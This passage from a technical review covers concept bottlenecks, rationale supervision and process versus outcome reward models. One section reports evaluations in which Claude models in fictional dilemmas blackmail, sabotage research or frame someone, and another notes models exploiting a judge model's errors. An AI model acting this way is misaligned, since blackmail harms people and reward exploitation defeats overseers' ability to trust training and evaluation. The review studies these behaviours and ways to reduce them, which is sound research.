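| Linear layer on fixed features | 95.2% | 30.7% | 91.9% | 52.1% |
| LSL | 86.9% | 55.1% | 88.9% | 59.1% |
| PCBM-h | 95.2% | 30.6% | 92.2% | 52.0% |
| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 86.0% | 71.9% |

(Yang and colleagues print 70.5% for KnoBo's last result, but their five skin datasets average 71.9%.)

On reversed x-rays, KnoBo beats the fine-tuned network by 41.8 points but beats LSL by only 3.7, so a model with the same extra information as KnoBo can get most of the improvement without a bottleneck. On skin lesions, KnoBo leads LSL by 12.8 points, and almost 10 of those come from a single dataset, where KnoBo scored 77.5% and LSL scored 27.9%. The confounding factor in that dataset is whether the image came from Barcelona or Vienna.

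These are yes-or-no tasks with balanced test sets, so guessing gives 50%. KnoBo's x-ray average of 58.8% is not far above that. It scored 38.8% when the groups differed in age and 45.3% when they differed in position, which means its predictions still matched the patient group more often than the disease. It scored 52.3% on x-rays from two different sources. The fine-tuned network did far worse on all three, at 3.2%, 2.7% and 0.1%.

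KnoBo probably does better because its concept classifiers learn from other images, where nobody has tied the diagnosis to a patient group. TravelingBirds models lack this protection because they learn their concepts from the misleading images. But KnoBo's final layer still trains on the confounded data, and it can give weight to any concept that tracks age. To limit this, Yang and colleagues use a language model to label each concept as counting for or against a diagnosis, and they penalize weights that don't match the labels. Without the penalty, the overall x-ray score, which also covers five ordinary datasets, fell from 73.7 to 71.7, while the skin score barely changed.

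The side channel in PCBM-h seems to have removed the benefit, since the model's results on reversed data almost match those of the plain linear layer. Choosing concepts from the confounded data did not work well either. LaBo, which does this, scored 34.8% on reversed x-rays.

KnoBo's reliability came with a lower score on ordinary skin images, 78.1% compared with 84.3% for the fine-tuned network. On ordinary x-rays, it came within two points of the best model.

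### Agents that follow the wrong cue

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play Atari games using concepts such as the positions of objects and the distances between them. They converted each agent's policy into a decision tree so that people could follow the agent's choices.

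The tree for the table-tennis game Pong showed that the agent was tracking the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball. The game moves that paddle to follow the ball, so their vertical positions are 99.6% correlated. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the scores of both the concept agent and an ordinary agent trained on pixels fell to the level of random play. Named concepts had not prevented the shortcut, because the opponent's position was one of them.

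The concepts did make the problem easy to find and fix. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list and trained an agent that could play both versions. The pixel agents got no equivalent help and had to find the objects on the screen, while the concept agents received nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory. The experiment therefore shows that it helps when a person knows which cue to remove, but it is not a fair test of concept supervision.

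Repairing the Pong shortcut may not require named concepts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) reports that masking the screen so that the agent concentrates on objects can reduce the shortcut without a full symbolic description of the game.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses a larger set of modified games to compare agents that receive objects with agents that receive pixels. The object-based agents coped better mainly with visual changes, but shortcuts persisted when the rules of movement changed. Recolouring a ball doesn't change the best response to its position. If the ball moves differently, a policy can read every position correctly and still choose the wrong action, because the link from concepts to the right action has changed.

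The reward can also teach the wrong link from the start. In the game Kangaroo, punching monkeys earns more points than climbing to rescue the young kangaroo, so agents learned to stay and punch. Delfosse and colleagues' concept agent completed the level only after they added a reward for approaching the young kangaroo.

### Correcting concepts after a shift

If a model's concepts fail on new data, an expert can still correct them. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) tested this by turning random pixels in bird photographs black or white. The models had the same capacity and tuning budget where possible. The table shows how many birds each model identified. A post-hoc bottleneck reads its concepts from a network already trained on answers.

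| Model | Clean, no corrections | Noisy, no corrections | Clean, all concepts corrected | Noisy, all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 71.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 69.0% | 3.8% | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with side channel | 71.8% | 4.3% | 88.1% | 50.3% |

After the concepts were corrected, the side channel added 4.6 points on clean images and subtracted 33.5 on noisy ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*. An expert can correct the concepts, but the side channel's information still comes from the noisy image. Concept embedding models have the same weakness, because a correction selects a vector that the network computed from that image.

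The ordinary bottleneck recovers fully once an expert has set every concept, but the image then no longer affects the answer, so the 98.0% accuracy measures only how well true attributes identify a species. Without the expert's corrections, noise reduced the model's accuracy by 57 points.

To keep the extra information only where it is trustworthy, the researchers give each concept a fixed vector c̄ and add an image-dependent vector r(x), scaled by the model's certainty:

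v = c̄ + (1 − H(p)) · r(x).

The entropy H(p) of the predicted probability p is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the model is certain. The image-dependent part disappears at p = 0.5, and about 53% of it remains at p = 0.9. With a quarter of the bird concepts and 5% noise, this model identified 29.7% of the birds without corrections, compared with 24.1% for a concept embedding model. Both had exceeded 74% on clean images. The method also depends on the model being uncertain when it is wrong, but a network that has learned a shortcut can be confidently wrong.

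Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also repeated the TravelingBirds test. With the full list of concepts and no corrections, ordinary bottlenecks did better than their new model on the shuffled backgrounds. The researchers suggest that a fixed representation for each concept keeps out information about the background. But a hybrid with a side channel also beat the new model, which this explanation does not predict. When they removed most of the concepts, the new model did best.

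*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) found a similar failure on images that were half noise. A model whose answer rule could vary continuously with the image recovered poorly even when every concept was correct. Limiting the model to a fixed number of rules reduced the problem.

These experiments take corrections from dataset labels, but in a hospital someone has to make them. According to *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025), corrections on shifted medical images often require specialist knowledge and do not improve performance consistently across datasets.

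## Training on the reasons for a label

A concept label records that a bird has black wings, but not which part of the photograph shows them. The unit for black wings can therefore learn to respond to the background, as some of the TravelingBirds units may have done. A rationale can supply this information, either directly through marks on the input or through a written explanation, which gives a language model more text to learn from.

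### Penalizing the wrong evidence

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, mark what a network should ignore. Each example comes with a mask A, which is 1 for every input feature that should not matter and 0 elsewhere. The loss for one example is

−log ŷ_y + λ₁ · Σ_d (A_d · ∂s/∂x_d)² + λ₂ · Σᵢ θᵢ².

The first term is the usual one, where ŷ_y is the probability the network gives the correct label. In the second, s is the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes. The *input gradient* ∂s/∂x_d measures how much s changes when feature d changes slightly, so the term penalizes sensitivity to masked features. The third term keeps the weights θ small. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients for irrelevant features because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients for relevant features should be.

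Suppose a model has to separate arthritic knees (y = 1) from healthy ones (y = −1) using two numbers. The first, x₁, is a measurement of bone spurs that equals y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second, x₂, stands for the hospital and always equals y in the training data. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "arthritis" if the result is positive. In a linear model like this, the gradient for each feature is just its weight. With squared error and a mask on the hospital alone, the average loss is

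(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + 0.25 · w₁² + λ · w₂².

At the minimum, 0.25 · w₁ = λ · w₂, so a larger λ shifts weight from the hospital to the bone spurs. The table shows the result, including accuracy after the two hospitals swap roles.

| Penalty | Weight on spurs | Weight on hospital | Accuracy, training pattern | Accuracy, hospitals swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| On hospital, λ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 99.4% | 93.3% |
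| On hospital, λ = 10 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 98.0% | 97.4% |
| On both features, λ = 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 100% | 48% |

Without a penalty, the model puts all its weight on the hospital because that feature has no noise. Masking the hospital lowers accuracy on familiar data by 2 points and almost completely removes the shortcut. In the last row, the mask covers both features, so it gives no information about which one is the shortcut. Accuracy after the swap still rises from 0% to 48%, because the penalty spreads the weight over both features. Such a mask is a form of *regularization*, a general restraint that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

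Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in training but was random at test time. An ordinary network got 55% of the test digits right. Training with masks on the squares raised this to about 96%, the level reached on digits without squares. The method may need only a few masks. On a set of tiny coloured images, 50 masks (0.2% of the examples) made a network switch from one rule to another, as long as every training batch included masked examples.

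λ₁ is hard to tune on validation images from the same source, because they contain the same shortcut and a model that uses it will score well on them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal in size. The annotator also has to be able to point to the shortcut. A radiologist can mask a hospital's stamp in the corner of an x-ray, but not a slight difference in contrast that affects every pixel. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) notes that gradient penalties work only when the shortcut is an explicit input to the model.

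### When only the map changes

A gradient describes a network's behaviour at one point, so the penalty can miss a feature the network relies on. Suppose the network's score is flat around both values of x₂ that occur in training, −1 and 1, and jumps somewhere between them. The gradient and the penalty are then zero on every training x-ray, although the answer depends entirely on the hospital.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, narrow this loophole by penalizing the largest gradient anywhere within a set distance of the training example:

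λ · max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖.

Here m is the mask, and multiplying by it (⊙) ensures that only masked features vary. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so they estimate it by random sampling, search for it step by step, or compute an upper bound. They report accuracy on the group of images each model handles worst. For skin lesions, this was 51.7% without masks, 63.0% with the original penalty and 71.5% with the upper-bound version. For plants, it was 52.5%, 64.8% and 82.3%. The original penalty also cut average accuracy on skin lesions from 82.0% to 72.5%, apparently because it made the network insensitive to the lesion as well as to the masked area. The upper-bound version raised the average to 85.4%.

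For text, researchers often supervise *attention* instead. In each layer of a language model, attention weights set how much information each word's position takes from the others. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, use the loss

L = L_task(y, ŷ) + L_attention(a, â),

where a is 1 for words an annotator highlighted and 0 for the rest, and â contains the attention weights in the last layer. The loophole is wider here. By the last layer, the position of the word "great" already holds information from the rest of the sentence, so the model can attend to "great" while relying on something that reached that position from elsewhere.

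Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether supervising a model's attention changes which words it relies on. They trained a model with supervised attention to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then measured which words mattered using methods that the training had not targeted. On a scale where 100 means that every highlighted word ranks above every other word, the attention map's score rose from 35.6 to 78.6. The score from a method that traces each word's contribution through all the layers stayed almost the same, at 58.5 before and 58.4 after, which suggests that most of the change was in the attention map.

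Supervising a map that combines attention across all layers, and requiring a low explanation loss, made the model rely more on the highlighted words. The tracing method's score rose to 76.9, but accuracy on reviews from four other sources was 1.5 to 2.5 points lower than with no rationales. Supervising only the last layer had improved accuracy on those reviews by 0.2 to 2.1 points, even though it hardly changed which words the model relied on.

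### Random cues that help as much as human ones

An earlier experiment in visual question answering suggests where such gains can come from. In this task, a model answers questions about a photograph, but it can often guess the answer from the question alone. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes such guessing because each answer's frequency differs between the training and test sets. HINT and SCR, two methods that use gradients to make a model most sensitive to the image regions people consider relevant, had each improved accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 points.

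Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with deliberately bad cues. They tried inverting the human importance scores, so that irrelevant regions counted as relevant, and also tried random scores. The table shows test accuracy averaged over five runs. The same model without cues scored 40.1%.

| Cues | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
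| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

None of the differences between cues was statistically significant. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss works as regularization, since it reduces the model's reliance on which answers were common in training. They then dropped the cues and added a loss that pushes the score of every possible answer towards zero. Applying this loss to 1% of the training data gave a test accuracy of 48.9%. On a dataset where the answer frequencies stay the same between training and testing, human cues lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

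Models trained on the human cues relied on relevant regions more often than the others did, but even for these models, the most influential region was relevant in only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such tests are unfair to the methods, because many test questions concern objects missing from the image features the model receives, and the cues are noisy. On another dataset, GQA, choosing relevant objects by location selected an average of 5.4 objects per question, but only 2.6 had matching content. Better cues might therefore beat random ones. This does not explain why random cues produced an eight-point gain, so a study that attributes a gain to human rationales still needs to compare them with shuffled ones.

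### Gains on unfamiliar text

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, report some of the best results for marked rationales. They trained models on short film reviews with highlighted words and tested them on reviews from other sources. Supervising a gradient-based map left accuracy at about 94% on the original source but raised it from 90.7% to 92.0% on Amazon products, from 92.1% to 94.6% on restaurants, and from 89.8% to 95.5% on long film reviews. The best setting also raised the F1 score on an unseen dataset from 46.2 to 55.3 in a second task, where the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

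These gains depended on how the map was produced. Supervising gradients or attention usually helped, but training a separate network to produce the map often made results worse, in one case lowering accuracy on long film reviews to 74.7%. The best way to compare the map with the highlights differed between tasks. For reviews, marking every word found in a list of emotional words worked about as well as highlighting each review by hand, though it did worse on artificial tests of specific language skills.

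The number of rationales had a less predictable effect. Highlights on the 5% of reviews where the model's map was most diffuse gave 96.5% on long film reviews. Highlights on a random 50% gave 89.8%, no better than using no highlights.

Results this erratic suggest that chance played a role, and Joshi and colleagues ran each setting only three times. Ferreira and colleagues later ran much the same review experiment 15 times, with the same base model and the same comparison loss. On long film reviews, supervising a gradient-based map improved performance by 0.1 points, compared with 5.7 in the earlier study, and supervising attention improved it by 2.1. Much of the average improvement came from fewer runs failing badly on new data. Ferreira and colleagues did not repeat the sentence task, where Joshi and colleagues had found larger gains. Neither study tried random highlights.

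Kamp and colleagues tested attention supervision on four small language models and 14 tasks. Average performance improved in 27 of the 56 model-task combinations, about as many as expected by chance. In argument detection, supervision raised BERT's F1 score by 14% on topics absent from training, compared with 1% on familiar topics. The two models that read only from left to right gained nothing on either set of topics.

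### Using the marks to change the data

A developer can also use the marks to edit the training examples. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared this with supervising the map. They placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the type of clothing, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut agreed with the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images and was random at test time.

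Supervising the map increased the share of its weight on the clothes by up to 14 points on average, but improved average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Adding copies that showed only the clothes to the training data improved average accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This second method also raised accuracy on images of the clothes alone, most clearly for squares and for backgrounds that nearly always matched, which shows that it changed what the network used. It helped much less with the colour cast, which remains in the picture when the background is removed.

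Even these modest gains are larger than a developer could expect, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each loss using accuracy on the shortcut-free test images, which a developer would not have. The gains are also smaller than those of Ghitu and colleagues. Part of the reason may be that some of the training images contradicted the shortcut, whereas the grey square in Ross and colleagues' training digits always matched the label. The network had therefore already learned something about the clothes without the added losses.

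### What a marked reason costs

Joshi and colleagues timed crowd workers on 200 sentences from film reviews. Workers took an average of 141 seconds to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative, 110 seconds to highlight the words that justified a given label, and 263 seconds to do both. Asking for a reason therefore added about 87% to the time needed for a label. The ratio is more useful than the times, because 141 seconds is very slow for judging one sentence.

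Forty-eight hours of work produces either 1,229 labels or 657 labels with reasons. Joshi and colleagues added each set to 1,000 labelled sentences and tested the resulting models on pairs of film texts, each made up of a review and a version of it edited to reverse its meaning. The share of pairs in which the model got both right rose from 71.8% to 77.1% with the extra labels alone and to 78.7% with the labels and reasons. The 1.6-point difference is only slightly larger than the variation between runs. Spending the same time on reasons for the original 1,000 sentences gave 73.4%.

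One study recommends adding reasons to existing labels when the annotation budget is small. It found that 30 minutes of this helped about as much on unseen datasets as 24 hours of new labeling. But 30 minutes yields only 16 highlighted sentences, and it is hard to believe that so few could reliably help as much as 615 new labels.

For images, people mark the reason for a label by outlining a region, called a mask, instead of highlighting words. According to *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026), vision-language models are rapidly removing the need for people to draw these masks. But a model that outlines a bird well may not be able to identify the part of an x-ray that justifies a diagnosis.

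### Explanations as text

A written explanation can be something the model learns to produce or something it receives. To train a model to produce one after its answer, developers minimize

−log p(y | x) − Σₜ log p(eₜ | x, y, e₁, …, eₜ₋₁),

where eₜ is the t-th word of the explanation. In this order, the explanation cannot affect the answer it accompanies, since the model has already written that answer. It can affect later answers only through the weights, because the same network writes both. If the explanation comes first, the answer can also draw on its words.

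If the explanation is supplied as input, the model learns p(y | x, e) instead. This can make the task much easier in training, but new cases come without explanations, so the system has to retrieve explanations of similar cases or generate one. Kamp and colleagues' review of earlier work mentions that models that retrieve explanations improved on an artificial task, and that some larger language models improved when their prompts included automatically generated explanations. The effects of training a model to identify the rationale as a second output varied with the task and the model.

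Training models to produce explanations has looked more promising in recent work on larger models. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) tested models on tasks they had not been trained on. Training on several other tasks with labels alone improved performance, and adding written rationales improved it substantially more, especially in smaller models.

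### Teaching a model why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a model's behavior. The tests place Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model can pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this after different kinds of extra training. A token is a word or part of a word.

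| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the response | about 30 million | 3% |
| Larger version of the previous set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The drop from 15% to 3% comes closest to testing the effect of training on reasons. In both datasets the model always behaves well, but in the second it also discusses its values and obligations. Kutasov and colleagues obtained those responses by adding instructions about honesty, openness and respect for human decisions to the prompt, then removed the instructions before training. The instructions may have changed more than the stated reasons, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the reasons.

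The advice data are less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on them matched the results of the largest test-like dataset with about a twenty-eighth of the text. It also gave the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit covering a wider range of situations, whereas training on test-like dilemmas had not reduced misalignment on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training data it still misbehaved much more often than later models trained on other kinds of data.

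In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 19%, so advice on ethical subjects was not enough by itself. This check partly serves the same purpose as Shrestha and colleagues' random cues, since it rules out the possibility that any text on the subject would have been enough. It does not show whether better reasons or better advice made the difference, because the rewriting could have improved both.

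Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on explanations outside conversations, using documents about the constitution and stories that describe a well-behaved AI's reasons as well as its actions. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Most of these experiments used two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

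All of this training supervises text. The "reasoning" in the advice data is the explanation shown to the user, not a private train of thought. The loss only makes those words more probable, so it affects the model's internal computation indirectly, through whatever weight changes achieve that. Kutasov and colleagues evaluate the models' behaviour and do not examine their activations. They found that models which recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to resort to blackmail less often, which suggests that the documents taught the models more than how to recite a text. But the models' answers still differed depending on whether a question was about what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think, and this difference remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

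## Grading written reasoning steps instead of final answers

Process supervision grades the reasoning steps that a model writes itself, whereas training on written explanations teaches a model to imitate reasoning that it is shown. Most research on process supervision uses mathematics, where solutions divide into steps and answers are easy to check.

### One solution, two sets of labels

Suppose a clinic takes 12 knee x-rays a day for 5 days, discards 8 blurred ones, receives 20 from another clinic and divides them equally among 4 radiologists. Each should get 18. A model writes:

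1. 12 × 5 = 60
2. 60 − 8 = 42
3. 42 + 20 = 72
4. 72 ÷ 4 = 18

Step 2 should give 52, not 42, and 42 + 20 is 62, not 72. The first error loses ten x-rays and the second adds ten, so the written steps reach the right answer despite being wrong, as in a reasoning shortcut.

A *reward model* is a second model that scores solutions. An *outcome reward model* is trained only on whether the final answer is right. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained theirs to predict after every step whether the final answer would be right, so all four steps above would be labelled correct. A *process reward model* is trained on judgements of the steps. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake, and counted every step from there on as incorrect. Step 1 would then be labelled correct and the other three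 incorrect, even though 72 ÷ 4 does equal 18.

Both kinds of reward model can minimize the same loss,

−Σₜ [cₜ · log pₜ + (1 − cₜ) · log(1 − pₜ)],

where cₜ is the label for step t (1 or 0) and pₜ is the predicted probability that the label is 1. A reward model that gives every step a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.42 with the outcome labels and 7.01 with the process labels. Only the process labels teach it to object to step 2. Besides serving as a reward in training, the scores let developers pick the best of many solutions.

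### What step supervision improved

Uesato and colleagues compared the two approaches on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained some versions to imitate human-written solutions. They gave others five worked examples and then trained them on their own solutions, keeping either those with the right answer or those that an outcome reward model scored highest. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. The last column gives the share of right answers whose solution contained a wrong step.

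| Trained on | Chosen by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Own solutions with high outcome-model scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
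| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Models trained only on answers got nearly as many answers right as models trained on human solutions, but they made more mistakes in their reasoning steps. One such model reached the correct answer to a problem after writing that there are "2 days in a day".

The headline comparison is between imitating human solutions and training on answers, so it does not test the grading of steps. The last two rows come closer to testing it, and they show a small advantage for the process reward model. Because the raters often disagreed, the 4.4% could be anything from 0.6% to 8.3%, and the 3.5% anything from 0.5% to 6.5%. The process reward model also started from the outcome reward model's parameters and was trained on only 9,856 additional step labels.

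The outcome reward model did well because it had largely learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for the model than solving the problem to check the final answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where wrong steps can more easily lead to good results.

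On pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder collection, all the models got between 60% and 70% of the answers wrong, with no noticeable trend by type of supervision. Models that made fewer wrong steps on familiar problems did not do noticeably better on these.

### Making step labels in bulk

Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reached a more favourable result in 2023 with about 80 times as many step labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 human judgements of steps in model-written solutions to MATH problems. Their system solved 78% of a representative sample of test problems when a process reward model chose among its solutions, significantly more than when an outcome reward model did. The process reward model also did better on recent science and mathematics exams that were not in its training data. This suggests that it generalizes better, but the two reward models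 were trained on different sets of solutions, so the difference in exam results may not be due to the labels alone.

Human step labels are expensive and hard to scale, especially where annotators need expertise (*MM-PRM*, 2025). A common substitute is to have a model continue many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. In the x-ray problem, a careful continuation from step 2 computes 42 + 20 = 62 and ends at 15.5, so step 2 gets a low score. But a model that notices the error and starts again will still reach 18, which makes step 2 look correct. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that a step can be wrong even if the right answer is reachable from it.

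The difference shows up on ProcessBench, a test in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. Fan and colleagues list two process reward models built on the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The one trained on PRM800K has an average F1 score of 56.5, and the one trained on sampled continuations has 28.9. Their scores are close on grade-school problems, at 68.2 and 62.5, but far apart on olympiad problems, at 50.7 and 13.7. The two models were also trained on different problems, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

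### Why developers turned to outcome rewards

Companies disclose little about how they train their current models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is the most influential of those that have published their methods. Its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (2025) learned mainly from whether its final answers were right. Fan and colleagues write that reinforcement learning has since become increasingly important in training language models.

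One reason to reward outcomes is that they are cheaper to grade. A program can check a numerical answer or run code against tests, while a person or another model usually has to judge a step. DeepSeek's researchers also reported that a single step is hard to define, and that a model in training learns to exploit the mistakes of a trained judge model. Step grading is also limited by what the graders understand. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where a developer can measure a layout's area and power consumption without knowing how to design a good one.

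They still recommend process supervision where no reliable measure of the outcome exists. An assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits, an action's reward does not depend on whether it raises later ratings.

### How much information an outcome label carries

The experiments don't settle whether outcome labels lack necessary information or training methods use them poorly. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie argue for the second explanation in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025). Three works from 2026 identify conditions under which step labels help: Ren and Xie's *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Emadi's *The Critical Horizon*, and Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*. In the table, H is the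 number of steps.

| Work | What the outcome label records | Main assumption | Cost of having no step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Sum of the step rewards | Existing solutions cover the steps a better model would take | At most a power of H |
| Ren and Xie, sums | Sum of the step rewards | Same coverage | One extra factor of H in the error |
| Ren and Xie, all-or-nothing | Whether every step succeeded | Same coverage | Up to about 2^H solutions |
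| Emadi | Whether the final state is a success | Each step blurs the effect of earlier ones | Exponential in the distance from step to answer |
| Guo | Whether the answer is right | Models can reason differently and give the same answers | About H / ln H times as many solutions |

Jia and colleagues recover step rewards from totals. They look for rewards whose sums match the outcome labels on half of the data, then use those rewards as step labels for the other half. For any new way of choosing steps, the error in its estimated total reward is at most about

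H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n),

where n is the number of labelled solutions, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions (which must include the true one), and δ is the accepted chance of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new method is more likely than the old one to reach a given state and take a given step there.

Wrong step rewards could cancel in the total, as the two slips do in the x-ray problem. The proof addresses this by using states that many solutions share. If solutions reach a state by different routes and leave it by different routes, errors before and after that state can cancel reliably only if they are nearly the same on every route. In that case they also cancel in new solutions.

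Written reasoning fits this poorly because when a language model writes one token at a time, its state is the whole text so far. Once two solutions differ, they never share a state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage condition then applies to entire solutions. Suppose the old model picks the right option half the time at each of 20 steps, and the new one always does. C can be as low as 2 if solutions share states, but it is 2²⁰, or about a million, if every state contains the full history.

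Ren and Xie show that a penalty remains even when rewards add up and coverage is good. The error has an unavoidable extra factor of H, the number of steps. Because error shrinks only with the square root of the number of solutions, n, a 20-step task can need about 400 times as many solutions, ignoring constants. The practical difference can therefore be large even when the task is "not much harder" in Jia and colleagues' sense.

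Grading only final answers takes exponentially more data when a solution counts only if every step succeeds. For example, random attempts at a combination lock with two options at each of 20 positions succeed about once in a million tries, and a failure does not reveal which position was wrong. Labels for each position would reveal the combination after a few attempts. The gap can be exponential even with only two steps. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step problem in which the data needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward function when only the outcome is rewarded, but only about quadratically when each step has its own reward.

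### When early steps fade

Emadi asks how many outcomes it takes to tell whether step t was good or bad. With an accepted error of ε, the number is at least

n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) · Δ²).

Δ² measures how much the good and bad versions differ immediately after the step, and η is the largest share of that difference that survives each later step. If Δ² is 0.1, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 places before the end when η is 0.9, but only 32 places when η is 0.7. If different states always lead to different successors, η is 1 and the difference does not shrink.

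The same formula suggests that this matters less for getting answers right than for getting the steps themselves right. With η at 0.9, a step 100 places from the end can change the chance of success by at most about 0.08 percentage points. Outcome labels give little information about such a step because it hardly affects the outcome. This limit applies only to the model that produced the data. If that model's later steps are mostly guesswork, a good start rarely leads to a correct answer, but the same start could matter a great deal once those steps improve.

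Guo considers a different task, learning to judge whether a solution reaches the right answer. Guo predicts that a learner with step labels needs about 6.7 times fewer solutions when each has 20 steps, and 21.7 times fewer when each has 100. This applies only if models can produce the same answers through different steps. On MATH, where solutions averaged 14.3 steps, Guo measured a ratio of 4.8. The predicted ratio was 5.4, or 4.1 after allowing for wrong labels.

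Counting labels instead of solutions reverses the advantage. If each solution has 20 steps, 6.7 times fewer solutions still require about three times as many step labels as outcome labels, and outcome labels are often free. The theory behind the ratio is also weaker than the measurement. The two error bounds in Guo's theorem differ only by a logarithmic factor, so the ratio depends on a separate argument about searching for one hidden faulty step. Guo concedes that the bounds are too loose to be informative about real models at practical data sizes.

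These results are consistent. Guo's ratio is smaller than H, so it fits within the penalty that Jia and colleagues allow. Emadi places his setting outside that of Jia and colleagues because its coverage worsens exponentially with length. Ren and Xie's lock has good coverage, but its label is not a sum. Giving the whole reward to the last step would make it one, but the last state would then have to record whether every earlier step had succeeded, and random attempts would almost never reach the state where they all had.

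Showing a model correct steps is different from grading the steps it writes. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proves that if training shows every step, the number of examples needed does not grow with the length of the reasoning chain for some classes of models. Training on correct steps is closer to Uesato and colleagues' imitation of human solutions than to a process reward model.

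### Learning to judge steps from outcomes

Fan and colleagues trained a model to judge the steps of a solution, using no step labels in training. Given a problem and a proposed solution, the model writes out its reasoning, marks each step as valid or invalid, and gives a verdict on the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. Training makes everything in the responses with higher rewards more likely, including the reasoning and the step marks.

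They derive a lower bound on how much the thoughts reveal about the steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

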